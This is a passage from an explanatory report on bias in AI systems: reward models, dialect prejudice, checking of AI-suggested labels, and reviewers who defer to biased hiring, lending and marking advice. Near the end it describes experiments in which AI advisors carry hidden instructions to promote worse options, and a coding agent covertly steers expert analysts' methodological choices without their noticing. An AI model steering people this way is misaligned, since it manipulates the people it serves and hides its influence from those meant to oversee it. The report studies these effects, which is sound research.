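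Chatbot developers often collect preferences instead. A rater sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a *reward model*, which gives any answer a score. The usual formula is

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

Suppose raters compare two equally helpful answers, one in standard English and one in a dialect, and pick the standard one 60% of the time. Scores fitted to those choices would put the standard answer 0.41 higher. Developers then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. If it always gave the higher-scoring one, it would choose standard English 100% of the time. Developers normally limit how far this training can move the chatbot, so the real shift is smaller, but a mild preference among raters can still become a strong tendency in the model.

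### Whose view a label records

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) measured how much labels depend on the people who supply them. They asked 641 people in the United States to rate how offensive and how racist the same 15 posts were. Some posts expressed prejudice against Black people, and some contained swearing. Others were harmless posts in African American English (AAE), a group of dialects common among Black Americans, such as one that began "ain't no problem in cutting ppl off". Participants also answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including questions from a scale that measures denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities.

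People who scored higher on that scale rated the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so scores on the scale accounted for about a third of the variation in ratings. They also rated the AAE posts as more racist, but that correlation was only 0.09, which accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Black and white participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts.

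In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. Conservative raters found the AAE posts more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. Some of these posts contained swearing or reclaimed slurs, so the raters may have been reacting to particular words as well as to the dialect.

In what they call a pilot study, Sap and colleagues then compared the ratings with scores from Perspective, the comment-scoring system that users audited with IndieLabel. For anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people high on the racial-resentment scale and at 0.17 with those of people low on it, a difference just short of statistical significance. For AAE posts, the scores were closer to the ratings of people who believed there is one correct way to use English. The comparison can show only that the finished system agreed better with people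 who hold these views, not that the original annotators held them.

### What human feedback misses

Human feedback can remove a bias that raters see while leaving a less visible form of it in place. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) looked for the less visible form by adapting a linguistics technique called the *matched guise*, in which listeners judge speakers from recordings in different dialects. The researchers used 2,019 tweets in African American English (AAE), each with a translation into standard American English. One pair began "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". They put each version into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "A person who says this tends to be", and compared how likely a model was to continue with "intelligent", "lazy" or other adjectives.

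Researchers tested 12 versions of five language models. The adjectives that the models linked to African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans recorded among Americans since 1933. When the prompts mentioned African Americans explicitly, the models produced much more favourable adjectives.

Hofmann and colleagues studied the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3, which OpenAI trained without it, with its successor GPT-3.5. The table shows how favourable each model's top adjectives were, on a scale from −2 to 2.

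| Prompt | GPT-3, without human feedback | GPT-3.5, with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Names African Americans | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Gives a text in AAE | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The open stereotypes became much more positive, while the change in the hidden ones was too small to distinguish from chance. The comparison covers only one pair of models, which may differ in more than human feedback. However, GPT-4, which was also trained with human feedback, showed the same contrast between positive open stereotypes and negative hidden ones.

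The hidden stereotypes also affected decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of AAE speakers and 62.1% of speakers of standard English. When the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 27.7% of AAE speakers and 22.8% of speakers of standard English. No court would decide a case on such evidence, so the figures show the direction of the bias better than they show how much harm it would do in practice.

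The hidden bias may survive because of the way people give feedback. A rater can recognise an insulting statement about Black people and mark it down, but a rater who sees an unenthusiastic assessment of one job applicant cannot tell that the model would have been more positive if the applicant had written in standard English. Detecting that difference takes a paired test like the consumer group's. The later *Nature* version of the study, *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adds that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

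Research from 2025 and 2026 still finds biases of this kind. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models on real AAE posts and found that all six favoured continuations in standard English, such as "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Grammatical features of the dialect triggered the preference most strongly. This bias differs from the one in the trials, because a model can rewrite someone's dialect without rating the speaker less favourably.

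*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) is closer to the original experiment. It used pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in each dialect, and had models rate the writers' traits from either one tweet at a time or both together. It found stronger bias when the models compared the two. The consumer group submitted each application in a separate conversation, so its audit could underestimate dialect bias at a bank that uses a model to rank applicants against each other.

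Reward models, which pass raters' preferences on to chatbots, have the problem too. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a finding from *Rejected Dialects* (2025) that reward models were about 4% less accurate on average with African American dialect and often scored it lower than mainstream English. The 2026 paper also reports that the dialect makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it disproportionately. Training a chatbot with such a reward model may add to a bias that began in the data.

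Human feedback may make some hidden biases worse. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) studied aligned models, which have had further training to make them follow human values. These models appeared unbiased when the researchers asked about race directly, but showed more stereotypes than unaligned models in word-association tests. When a text was ambiguous, the early layers of the aligned models did not represent race, and the researchers think this is why the models' safeguards failed to activate. This resembles the failure of "fairness through unawareness".

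### Changing the raters, the labels or the model

Developers could recruit more varied raters, and Sap and colleagues suggest including people who speak AAE or who understand that its features are not offensive in themselves. Their results suggest that recruiting by race alone might change little, since Black and white participants rated the AAE posts about equally. Ratings varied more with attitudes, at least for the anti-Black posts. If the attitudes caused the differences in ratings, replacing the raters with people one standard deviation lower on the racial-resentment scale would raise the racism ratings of anti-Black posts by a substantial 0.57 standard deviations, but lower those of AAE posts by only 0.09. A developer would need to do something else as well to stop a filter from penalising the dialect.

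Developers can also keep the raters' disagreement in the data. If three of five raters call a post abusive, developers can train the model to predict that 60% instead of a single label, or to predict how different groups of raters would respond. A moderator could then see that most raters objected to a post but that speakers of the dialect did not. Sap and colleagues recommend this approach but did not test whether it reduces bias. A website that removes posts automatically would still have to choose whose objections are enough to remove one.

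The public could also help write the principles that raters apply, much as a panel might choose a bank's fairness criterion. This would give people outside the company a say in what counts as abusive or unfair. But raters would still have to apply the principles, and Sap and colleagues point out that some datasets show bias against AAE even though their annotators had detailed definitions of abuse. A principle such as "treat speakers of every dialect equally" would be especially hard to apply to one answer at a time, because raters would need to compare the model's answers to the same request written in different dialects.

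The measured improvements come from changing the model's internal calculations instead of its raters. Sun and colleagues reduced hidden stereotypes by strengthening the representation of race in a model's early layers. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used *activation steering*, which adds a chosen pattern to a model's internal signals while it runs. The researchers located the layers responsible for the dialect preference and pushed them towards AAE, which shifted the preference more than prompt instructions or additional training did. Developers would still need to check whether a model steered this way also judges AAE speakers more fairly, because it could write "Imma" without doing so.

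### Checking labels that a model suggests

Labelling by hand is slow, so developers often use *pre-annotation*, in which a model suggests each label and a person checks it. If the model is biased, the checker is supposed to stop the bias from entering the next training set.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested how well people check AI suggestions with 2,784 participants in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for the company's greenhouse gas emissions that supposedly came from an AI, and had to say whether the figure was right. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. The task involves no social groups and has objectively correct answers, so the experiment shows how checking fails but not how people would handle a socially biased label.

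The researchers varied three things at random:

- *Effort.* Half the participants had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. The others only had to mark it as wrong.
- *First impressions.* The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- *Pay.* Half could win a bonus of £0.75, on top of the basic £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%.

Everyone's score came from the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. People who had to type in a correction rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers accounted for age, attitudes and other factors. Neither the first impressions nor the bonus had a consistent effect.

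These scores are low, since someone who rejected every suggestion without looking at the tables would have scored 57%. Participants caught 82% of misspelled figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or column, but only 31% of errors that they had to understand the reporting rules to recognise. A label that wrongly marks a dialect post as abusive is probably more like the last type, because a checker would notice nothing wrong without knowing how dialect speakers use the words.

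Bias can persist even when checkers catch some errors. For example, a filter might wrongly flag 100 of every 1,000 harmless posts in AAE and 50 of every 1,000 in standard English. If checkers catch 31% of the mistakes in each group, 69 and about 35 wrong flags remain. If they catch 82%, 18 and 9 remain. The higher catch rate leaves far fewer wrong flags, but harmless AAE posts are still twice as likely to be wrongly flagged. To reduce that ratio, checkers would have to catch a larger share of the mistakes in AAE posts than in standard English posts.

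Requiring extra work to reject a suggested label would probably make bias harder to correct. Checkers who must write a justification whenever they remove an "abusive" label have a reason to leave it in place, which harms the people whose posts are mislabeled. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge whether the labels are right and another correct the wrong ones, so that rejecting a label takes no more effort than accepting it.

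People's attitudes towards AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. A week earlier, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about AI and automation. The more sceptical ones missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct suggestions. The design probably favoured them, because more than half of the scored suggestions were wrong. With a model that is right 95% of the time, rejecting suggestions as readily could introduce more errors than it removes.

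Most participants who had not taken the survey performed like people favourable to AI. Developers who recruit annotators in the usual way may therefore get relatively trusting ones. Beck and colleagues warn that AI researchers who check labels themselves may be even more trusting.

Agreement between checkers does not show that the labels are good. Beck and colleagues note that several people can agree because they all saw the same suggestion. They also cite research in which people checking a model's suggestions made more systematic errors and fewer random ones than people labelling without suggestions. A new model can learn these systematic errors as if they were correct.

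### People who learn a model's bias

Bias can also pass from models back to people. Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied this in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, starting with a very small human bias unrelated to social groups. Fifty people looked at each set of 12 faces for half a second and said whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53% of the time.

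The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 answers. It chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets, so the bias had grown from 3 points to 15. They suspected that noise in the answers caused the increase and tested this by training the model on two kinds of artificial labels. When the labels were correct except for 3% switched to "more sad", the model's bias stayed at 3 points. When the labels were random except that 53% were "more sad", the model chose "more sad" every time.

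The second result occurs because, when the faces don't help predict a label, the best strategy is to always guess the more common one, which is right 53% of the time. Guessing "more sad" for a random 53% of the sets would be right only about 50% of the time. Ratings of offensiveness are also noisy because people disagree so much, so a model trained on them may exaggerate a slight leaning among the raters in the same way.

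A new group of 50 people then did the task. They gave their own answer, saw the biased model's answer, and could then change theirs. Before working with the model, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. While working with it, they chose "more sad" in 56.3% of the answers they gave before seeing the model's, and this figure reached 61.4% in the last of six rounds. The average increase was large (0.84 standard deviations).

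Three other groups of 50 helped show why. Some saw answers from people instead of the model, and some received false information about where the answers came from. The table gives the average rise in "more sad" answers, in percentage points.

| Source of the answers | Participants believed it was an AI | Participants believed it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Biased model | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| People | 2.5 | 0.9 |

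Participants who saw people's answers, and knew that people had given them, showed a rise of 0.9 points, which could easily be due to chance. The other three rises were statistically significant, so both the model's stronger bias and the belief that an AI had produced the answers contributed.

Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect when people estimated what percentage of the dots moving on a screen were moving to the right. A program that overestimated the figure by about 25 percentage points raised participants' own estimates by 2 points on average, a small effect (0.28 standard deviations). In a follow-up with 50 new people and more practice, the bias reached 5 points (0.72 standard deviations). An accurate program made people more accurate. Participants thought the accurate program had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had influenced them equally.

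Their third experiment dealt with a social stereotype. The image generator Stable Diffusion depicted 85% of "financial managers" as white men, although men of all races hold only 44% of these jobs in the United States. Participants saw photographs of six people, a man and a woman from each of three racial groups, and chose the one most likely to be a financial manager. After viewing the generated pictures, they chose white men 38.2% of the time, up from 32.4%. In a comparison group that viewed abstract patterns instead, that share fell slightly, from 28.4% to 27.3%. The difference between the groups was medium-sized (0.46 standard deviations), and the researchers found the same result in a follow-up with a slightly different task.

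These experiments cover one pass through the loop, from people to a model and back to people. Glickman and Sharot did not train a second model on answers from people the first model had influenced, so they did not measure whether the bias keeps growing or levels off. They also did not test how long the effect lasts.

### Errors that remain when the model is gone

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) tested how people make decisions after they stop receiving a model's advice. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. For half of them, a majority of dark cells meant the patient was ill, and for the other half it meant the patient was healthy. A supposed AI gave the right answer for 50 of 60 pictures but was always wrong about the ten in which 40% of the cells were dark. People could easily classify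 these pictures without help.

In the first experiment, with 169 students, those who had the AI's advice got 2.2 of the ten pictures wrong on average, compared with 0.7 for those who worked alone. In the two later experiments, the 199 and 197 people recruited online then classified more pictures without the AI. Vicente and Matute repeated the test in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) with 243 new participants, this time using an AI that was always wrong about pictures with 60% dark cells. The table gives error rates on the type of picture that the AI got wrong. The 2026 row leaves out a group warned about AI errors before using the AI.

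| Experiment | While using the AI | After the AI was switched off | People who had not used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, third experiment | 35% | 24% | 6% |

In all three experiments, people who had used the AI continued to make its mistakes several times as often as people who had not. They also applied its bias to new pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, where neither answer was correct. They were more likely than the others to choose the answer that matched the AI's earlier mistakes. Many did this even though they had noticed the AI was unreliable. In the third experiment of 2023, 81% of participants said they had seen it make errors.

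The effect is consistent, but all of this evidence comes from one research group using nearly the same task. Participants classified the second set of pictures in the same session as the first, and the 2026 online experiments took about 14 minutes in all. The results show that people can keep repeating a model's errors for minutes after its advice stops. They don't show whether this lasts for weeks or happens to experienced doctors or loan officers. The pictures were also unrelated to race, gender or age, so the best evidence that people learn social bias from a model is still the experiment with financial managers.

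When a bank replaces a biased lending model, officers who used the old model may repeat its errors as they label cases to train the new one, and they may all agree because they learned from it. As a precaution, the bank could have people who have never seen the old model's scores label a random sample of the same cases, without any suggested labels. If the officers rated young applicants lower than the second group did, the bank could check those cases against repayment records where it has them, and look for the cause before training the new model.

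## When reviewers follow biased advice

Reviewers who adopt a model's bias can carry it into their decisions about applicants. How much of it remains depends on which of the model's recommendations they override.

### The arithmetic of review

A reviewer can change a recommendation in two ways, by rejecting someone the model selected or by rescuing someone it rejected. A group's final selection rate is therefore

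final selection rate = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)p,

where s is the share of the group that the model selects, r is the share of those selections that the reviewer rejects, and p is the share of the model's rejections that the reviewer rescues.

Suppose a model selects 60 of 100 people in group A and 40 of 100 in group B, although the groups are equally qualified. Reviewers see all 200 cases and override 20. The table shows three ways they might do so.

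| Overrides | Group A: rejected / rescued | Group B: rejected / rescued | Finally selected, A and B | Selection gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 60 and 40 | 20 points |
| Spread evenly | 6 / 4 | 4 / 6 | 58 and 42 | 16 points |
| Following a stereotype | 3 / 7 | 7 / 3 | 64 and 36 | 28 points |
| Aimed at the bias | 6 / 0 | 0 / 14 | 54 and 54 | 0 points |

Reviewers who spread their overrides evenly reject 10% of the model's selections and rescue 10% of its rejections in both groups. For group A, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%. For group B, it gives 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 42%. These reviewers treat the groups alike, yet they remove only a fifth of the gap. If r and p are the same for both groups, subtracting one group's formula from the other's leaves

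final gap = model's gap × (1 − r − p).

Here that is 20 × 0.8, or 16 points. Closing the gap this way would require r and p to add up to 1, as they would if reviewers overrode half of all recommendations. Everyone's chance of selection would then be p, so the model's recommendations would have no effect on who is selected.

Reviewers who follow a stereotype in favour of group A mostly accept the model's selections from that group and overturn many of its rejections. They are harder on group B. This pattern, called selective adherence, widens the gap between the groups from 20 points to 28. A manager who counted only overrides could not tell these reviewers from the ones who closed the gap, because both overrode 10% of recommendations. Reviewers can close a 20-point gap with 20 overrides only if every override brings the groups closer together.

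The bank's officers have a harder task because they never see the applicants the model rejected, so p is always zero. They could equalize groups A and B only by rejecting 20 of the 60 people selected from group A. That would leave 40 people selected from each group, without helping anyone in group B.

### Why one file does not show a gap between groups

Reviewers have to know about a bias to target it with their overrides. Suppose a lending model selects applicants who score at least 50 points but gives everyone in group B five points too few. An officer opens the file of a group B applicant with 47 points and sees modest savings and a short credit history. Both facts are correct, and the officer has probably rejected people from group A with similar files. The officer could recognise the bias by learning that an identical applicant from group A would have scored 52, but the file contains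 no such comparison.

Officers who keep a tally may not notice either. If ten officers share the 200 cases equally, each sees about ten people from each group, and the model selects about six from group A and four from group B. Selecting people by coin toss would produce a difference of two or more about half the time. Across all 200 cases, the model selects 60 people from group A and 40 from group B, and coin tosses would produce a difference that large less than 1% of the time. The bank therefore needs somebody to combine the officers' records.

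However, officers can sometimes reduce a gap without knowing it exists. Suppose 50 people in each group are suitable, and the model's only mistakes are selecting ten unsuitable people from group A and rejecting ten suitable people from group B. An officer who judged every file correctly would reverse all 20 recommendations and close the gap, and one who caught half of each kind of mistake would halve it. This works only if officers can spot the mistakes from the files. If they caught 31% of them, as Beck and colleagues' checkers did with the least obvious errors, the gap would still be about 14 points.

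### When the advice favours one race

Many employers rely on people to catch a hiring model's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. (This Wilson is not the lead author of *Humanwashing*.) To test whether such review removes racial bias, the researchers had 528 people in the United States screen résumés with advice from a simulated AI.

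In each screening, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the applicants were qualified. Two were White men, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic men. The fifth applicant had experience in a different line of work, and the researchers discarded any screening in which a participant chose him. In the remaining screenings, participants picked three of the four qualified men, so they had to favour one race by two to one.

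ChatGPT wrote the work histories. Forty other people rated them, and the researchers used the four most evenly rated histories for each job. Names and memberships, such as a position in a Black student union, indicated race. Of the 16 jobs, eight were high-status, with average salaries above $110,000, such as nurse practitioner, and eight were low-status, with average salaries below $35,000, such as housekeeper.

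The researchers generated the advice themselves:

- *Neutral* advice recommended one White man and one man from the other group.
- *Severely biased* advice recommended both qualified men of one race and neither of the other.
- *Moderately biased* advice copied real models. The researchers had three language models rank the résumés for each job and measured how often White men came out ahead. Some participants received advice that favoured White men at that rate, and others received advice that favoured the other group at the same rate.

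Each participant first did a screening without advice, then one with each kind of advice in random order. The researchers discarded several hundred screenings because participants had chosen the unqualified applicant or because an error affected the advice, which left 1,526. The table shows how often the advice favoured White men and how often participants did, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

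| Advice | High-status jobs: advice | High-status jobs: participants | Low-status jobs: advice | Low-status jobs: participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate bias for White men | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate bias for the other group | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe bias for White men | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe bias for the other group | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

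Participants' choices were close to even without advice and did not differ significantly with neutral advice. When the advice was moderately biased, participants favoured White men about as often as the advice did. They resisted severe bias a little, going against it in 9% to 15% of screenings. The pattern was similar whether the other applicants were Black, Asian or Hispanic.

These percentages can be converted into selection rates. If 90% of screenings end with two White men and one other man, and 10% end with one White man and two other men, White men have a 95% chance of an interview and the others have a 55% chance, a gap of 40 percentage points. With the moderate bias copied from real models, participants favoured White men for 75% of high-status jobs. That gives selection rates of 87.5% for White men and 62.5% for the others. The second rate is 71% of the first, which is below the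 four-fifths threshold.

The participants may have followed biased advice without being careless. The four applicants were about equally qualified, so someone who followed the advice was breaking a tie rather than choosing a worse candidate. Even with the applicants side by side, participants had almost no way to tell a biased AI from an unbiased one. Each saw only one screening with severe bias, and a program that recommended two of the four qualified men at random would pick two of the same race a third of the time. But an employer that uses a biased model to break thousands of ties will still discriminate.

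Distrusting the advice only partly protected participants from its bias. After the screenings, participants rated how good the recommendations were and how important they had been to their decisions. Those who rated the advice as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White men for high-status jobs when it was severely biased against White men. Participants who called the advice unimportant shifted their choices by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49 points when it contradicted them. Wilson and colleagues suspect that this is because people notice familiar stereotypes more easily. This analysis was exploratory, and participants rated all the advice together, so their ratings do not show what they thought of the severely biased advice in particular.

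The researchers also tested whether an *implicit association test* would help. This test measures which ideas people link by timing them as they sort words and pictures, and some employers use it in training on unconscious bias. Half the participants took it before the screenings and half afterwards. Those who took it first appeared to favour applicants who went against the stereotype up to 13% more often. The order of the tasks had a significant effect that depended on the status of the job, but none of the individual comparisons behind the 13% figure was significant. These results also combine screenings with and without advice, so they may reflect a general change in how people chose rather than greater resistance to the AI. Scores on the test did not predict people's choices.

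The experiment has other limits. The participants came from an online recruitment site, and they were not choosing colleagues or answering to an employer, although those with hiring experience showed no detectable difference in behavior. The screening without advice always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the later ones. These effects are unlikely to explain much, because the neutral screening also came later and its results stayed close to even. However, the fixed order prevented the study from testing whether people keep a model's preferences once the advice stops, as Vicente and Matute's participants kept making a model's mistakes.

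Real recruiters may also be less even-handed than these participants were on their own. In a 2004 field experiment cited by Wilson and colleagues, résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks than résumés with Black names. Where hiring is biased in this way, recruiters who readily follow a fair model could make fairer decisions.

### Why the type of model matters

Wilson and colleagues simulated their AI's recommendations, so every bias of a given strength looked the same to participants. Real models make different kinds of mistakes, and people may find some more convincing than others. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) compared advice from three models and measured differences between women and men.

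Participants, recruited online in 2019, read eight short biographies of real people, with names and job titles removed, and had to pick the four people who had a particular job, such as surgeon. The other four had a job that models often confused with it, such as physician. Each group of four contained two women and two men. Participants chose either alone or with recommendations labelled as coming from an AI. The screen looked the same whichever model supplied the recommendations.

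One model was a *bag of words*, which gives each word in a biography a weight and adds up the weights, ignoring word order. Another was a neural network, which can combine words in more complicated ways. The third picked people at random. The researchers measured bias as the true positive rate for women minus the rate for men, so a positive number means women with the job had a better chance of selection than men with the job. The table shows this difference in percentage points for the four jobs in which it was ever statistically significant, with asterisks marking the significant results.

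| Who chose | Paralegal | Surgeon | Physician | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 9* | −6 | −2 | 10* |
| Neural network alone | 11* | −7* | 9* | 3 |
| People with the neural network | 3 | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| Bag of words alone | 23* | −16* | 5 | 4 |
| People with the bag of words | 15* | −16* | 6 | 7 |
| People with random advice | 7 | −13* | 0 | 3 |

People who used the neural network showed no significant gender gap in any job, even where they had one when working alone. With the bag of words, participants favoured female paralegals by 15 points and male surgeons by 16, the same as the model's own gap for surgeons. Peng and colleagues write that the neural network had no significant bias by itself, but their table shows significant bias in three jobs. If the table is right, a fairer model does not fully explain the fairer results, and how people used the network's advice must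 also have mattered.

When the bag-of-words model was wrong, participants made the same choice as the model 70% to 81% of the time, depending on the job. With the neural network, they did so 50% to 66% of the time, about the same as with random advice. Peng and colleagues suggest that people found the simpler model's choices easier to understand. Many hospital words in a biography might lead a person, as well as a program that counts words, to choose "surgeon".

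That explanation is uncertain because participants never saw the models' reasons. People may also have made some of the same mistakes without any advice. Peng and colleagues found that people working alone agreed with the two models about equally often, but they compared all choices, not just the wrong ones. For surgeons, people who received random recommendations favoured men by 13 points, even though such recommendations have no systematic preference for men. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from the participants or from chance.

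Participants were also more accurate with the model they followed more, the bag of words. They found 74% of the surgeons with its help and 68% with the neural network's, although the network did better by itself (89% against 82%). An employer that looked only at accuracy would therefore choose the combination with the larger gender gap. These results show that employers need to test a model and its users together, because neither one's bias reliably predicts the combined result. Today's language models are too different from both of these programs for the results to show which current model would be safer.

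### Deference where no social group is involved

Wilson and colleagues studied racial bias, and Peng and colleagues studied gender bias. Other experiments measure how readily people defer to AI but don't compare social groups, so they cannot show discrimination. They do help explain why reviewers leave a biased recommendation in place.

In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked teachers to revise a deliberately wrong mark on a piece of student work. All the teachers saw the same work, but the researchers randomly varied whether the mark was too harsh or too lenient and whether they attributed it to a person or an AI. They measured how far each revised mark was from an objective rating. More than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*.

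When a mark was too harsh, the error left after teachers reviewed it was 22% larger if they believed an AI had given the mark. When the mark was too lenient, this belief made no detectable difference, so these teachers did not simply trust AI more in general. They attributed more ability and responsibility to the AI when its marks were too harsh, and Goulas and colleagues estimate that this explains over half of the effect.

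Monash University reports that younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. A school that chose its most enthusiastic AI users to check the system might therefore choose the people least likely to correct it.

The study did not compare groups of students, but the effect it found could harm one group more if an AI marks that group too low more often. Suppose an AI gives marks that are 20 points too low to 30 of every 100 essays by second-language speakers and 10 of every 100 essays by other students. Without review, second-language speakers lose 4 points more on average. If teachers correct half of each error, as they might when they think a colleague gave the mark, the difference falls to 2 points. If the remaining error is 22% larger because they think an AI gave the mark, the difference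 falls only to 2.4 points.

People may also fail to recognise advice that works against them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people rated their options in financial or emotional decisions before and after talking to an AI advisor. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones. Some advisors had a hidden instruction to promote a worse option, which made the odds of people preferring it about five to eight times higher. Between 76% and 87% of the people who used these advisors still called them helpful. A bank that asked its officers whether they found a model useful would therefore learn little about whether it was misleading them.

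### Experts and the choices behind an analysis

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic published *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin that tested whether reviewers with specialist knowledge rely on their own judgement. Fifty professional analysts who specialise in working out cause and effect from data evaluated an advisory service for an invented farming cooperative and recommended whether to extend it to all farms or end it. They worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

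*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four methodological decisions the analysts faced before making their recommendation, each with two defensible options. They had to choose whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, and which of two methods to use for comparing farms. They also had to choose whether to assess all members or only enrolled farms, and whether to count every farm equally or give larger producers more weight. For each decision, and for the final recommendation, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to argue for its side honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its mind if the evidence clearly contradicted that side, according to the German news report *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (KIberblick, 2026).

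Across four methodological decisions, the analysts chose the agent's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. They chose an option about 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. Even analysts who had already taken a side were 53 points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed than when it agreed. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that research experience, education and trust in AI did not reliably change how much influence the agent had.

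The agent's preference about the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could have been due to chance. Yet Herdagdelen and colleagues could correctly predict 82% of the final recommendations from the coin tosses for the earlier decisions alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that checking only an agent's conclusion may come too late, after the choices that produced it.

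The analysts' own accounts gave little sign of this influence. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. They may have found those arguments convincing or simply gone along with them. Either way, an employer that asks reviewers to write down their reasons could receive the agent's arguments.

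Both options in the trial were defensible, so participants were not necessarily wrong to accept the agent's choice, and the trial does not show over-reliance in the strict sense. The agent also improved the work in other ways. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it. The sample was small, and KIberblick notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But chance is very unlikely to explain such a large effect on the methodological decisions.

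Choices like these also arise when analysts look for social bias. Suppose the bank asks an analyst to audit its equal-errors model with an agent's help. The gap between experienced and young workers disappears if the analyst compares only applicants with similar savings. If the agent favours that comparison, the analyst may report that the model treats both groups equally and sincerely believe they reached that conclusion independently. Asking the analyst to choose a comparison in advance might not be enough, because many participants in the trial switched sides when the agent disagreed. The bank could instead require every audit to report the gap both for all applicants and for those with similar savings.

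## When overrides add bias and when they remove it

Reviewers who resist a model's influence do not necessarily make its decisions fairer. An override may correct a mistake about one person, or it may reflect the reviewer's views about that person's group. Researchers have found very different results from overrides in an experiment with European recruiters and bankers, in American courts and in child-protection agencies.

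### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The researchers asked 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to, with real money at stake.

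The applicants were 528 members of the public from the same two countries. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, and they solved 61 on average. Each also borrowed 100 points, worth €4.30, and invested them in a project that returned 300. They could then repay any amount, and repaid 108 points on average.

The researchers used these results to train four models, a "generic" and a "fair" one each for hiring and lending. The generic models used the applicant's age, education, income, interview score, gender and nationality. The fair models left out gender and nationality, because the bias-reduction software the researchers tried first did not give satisfactory results when they protected both together. Hardt and colleagues reject this approach, known as "fairness through unawareness", since income, for example, could still act as a proxy for gender. Both generic models strongly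 favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and picked one person from each pair. The researchers randomly assigned 460 professionals to work alone, 474 to receive the fair model's advice and 477 to receive the generic model's. The advice graded each of an applicant's characteristics and gave an overall grade. For example, a generic model might put two minus signs beside "Female". The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid recruiters according to how many sums a chosen applicant had solved, and bankers according to how much a chosen applicant had repaid.

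The table uses figures from the researchers' fuller report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). It compares the applicants that participants chose with those the model recommended.

| Advice | Lending: points repaid, chosen applicants | Lending: recommended applicants | Hiring: sums solved, chosen applicants | Hiring: recommended applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 109.1 | – | 59.1 | – |
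| Fair model | 107.2 | 114.9 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Generic model | 109.8 | 119.8 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

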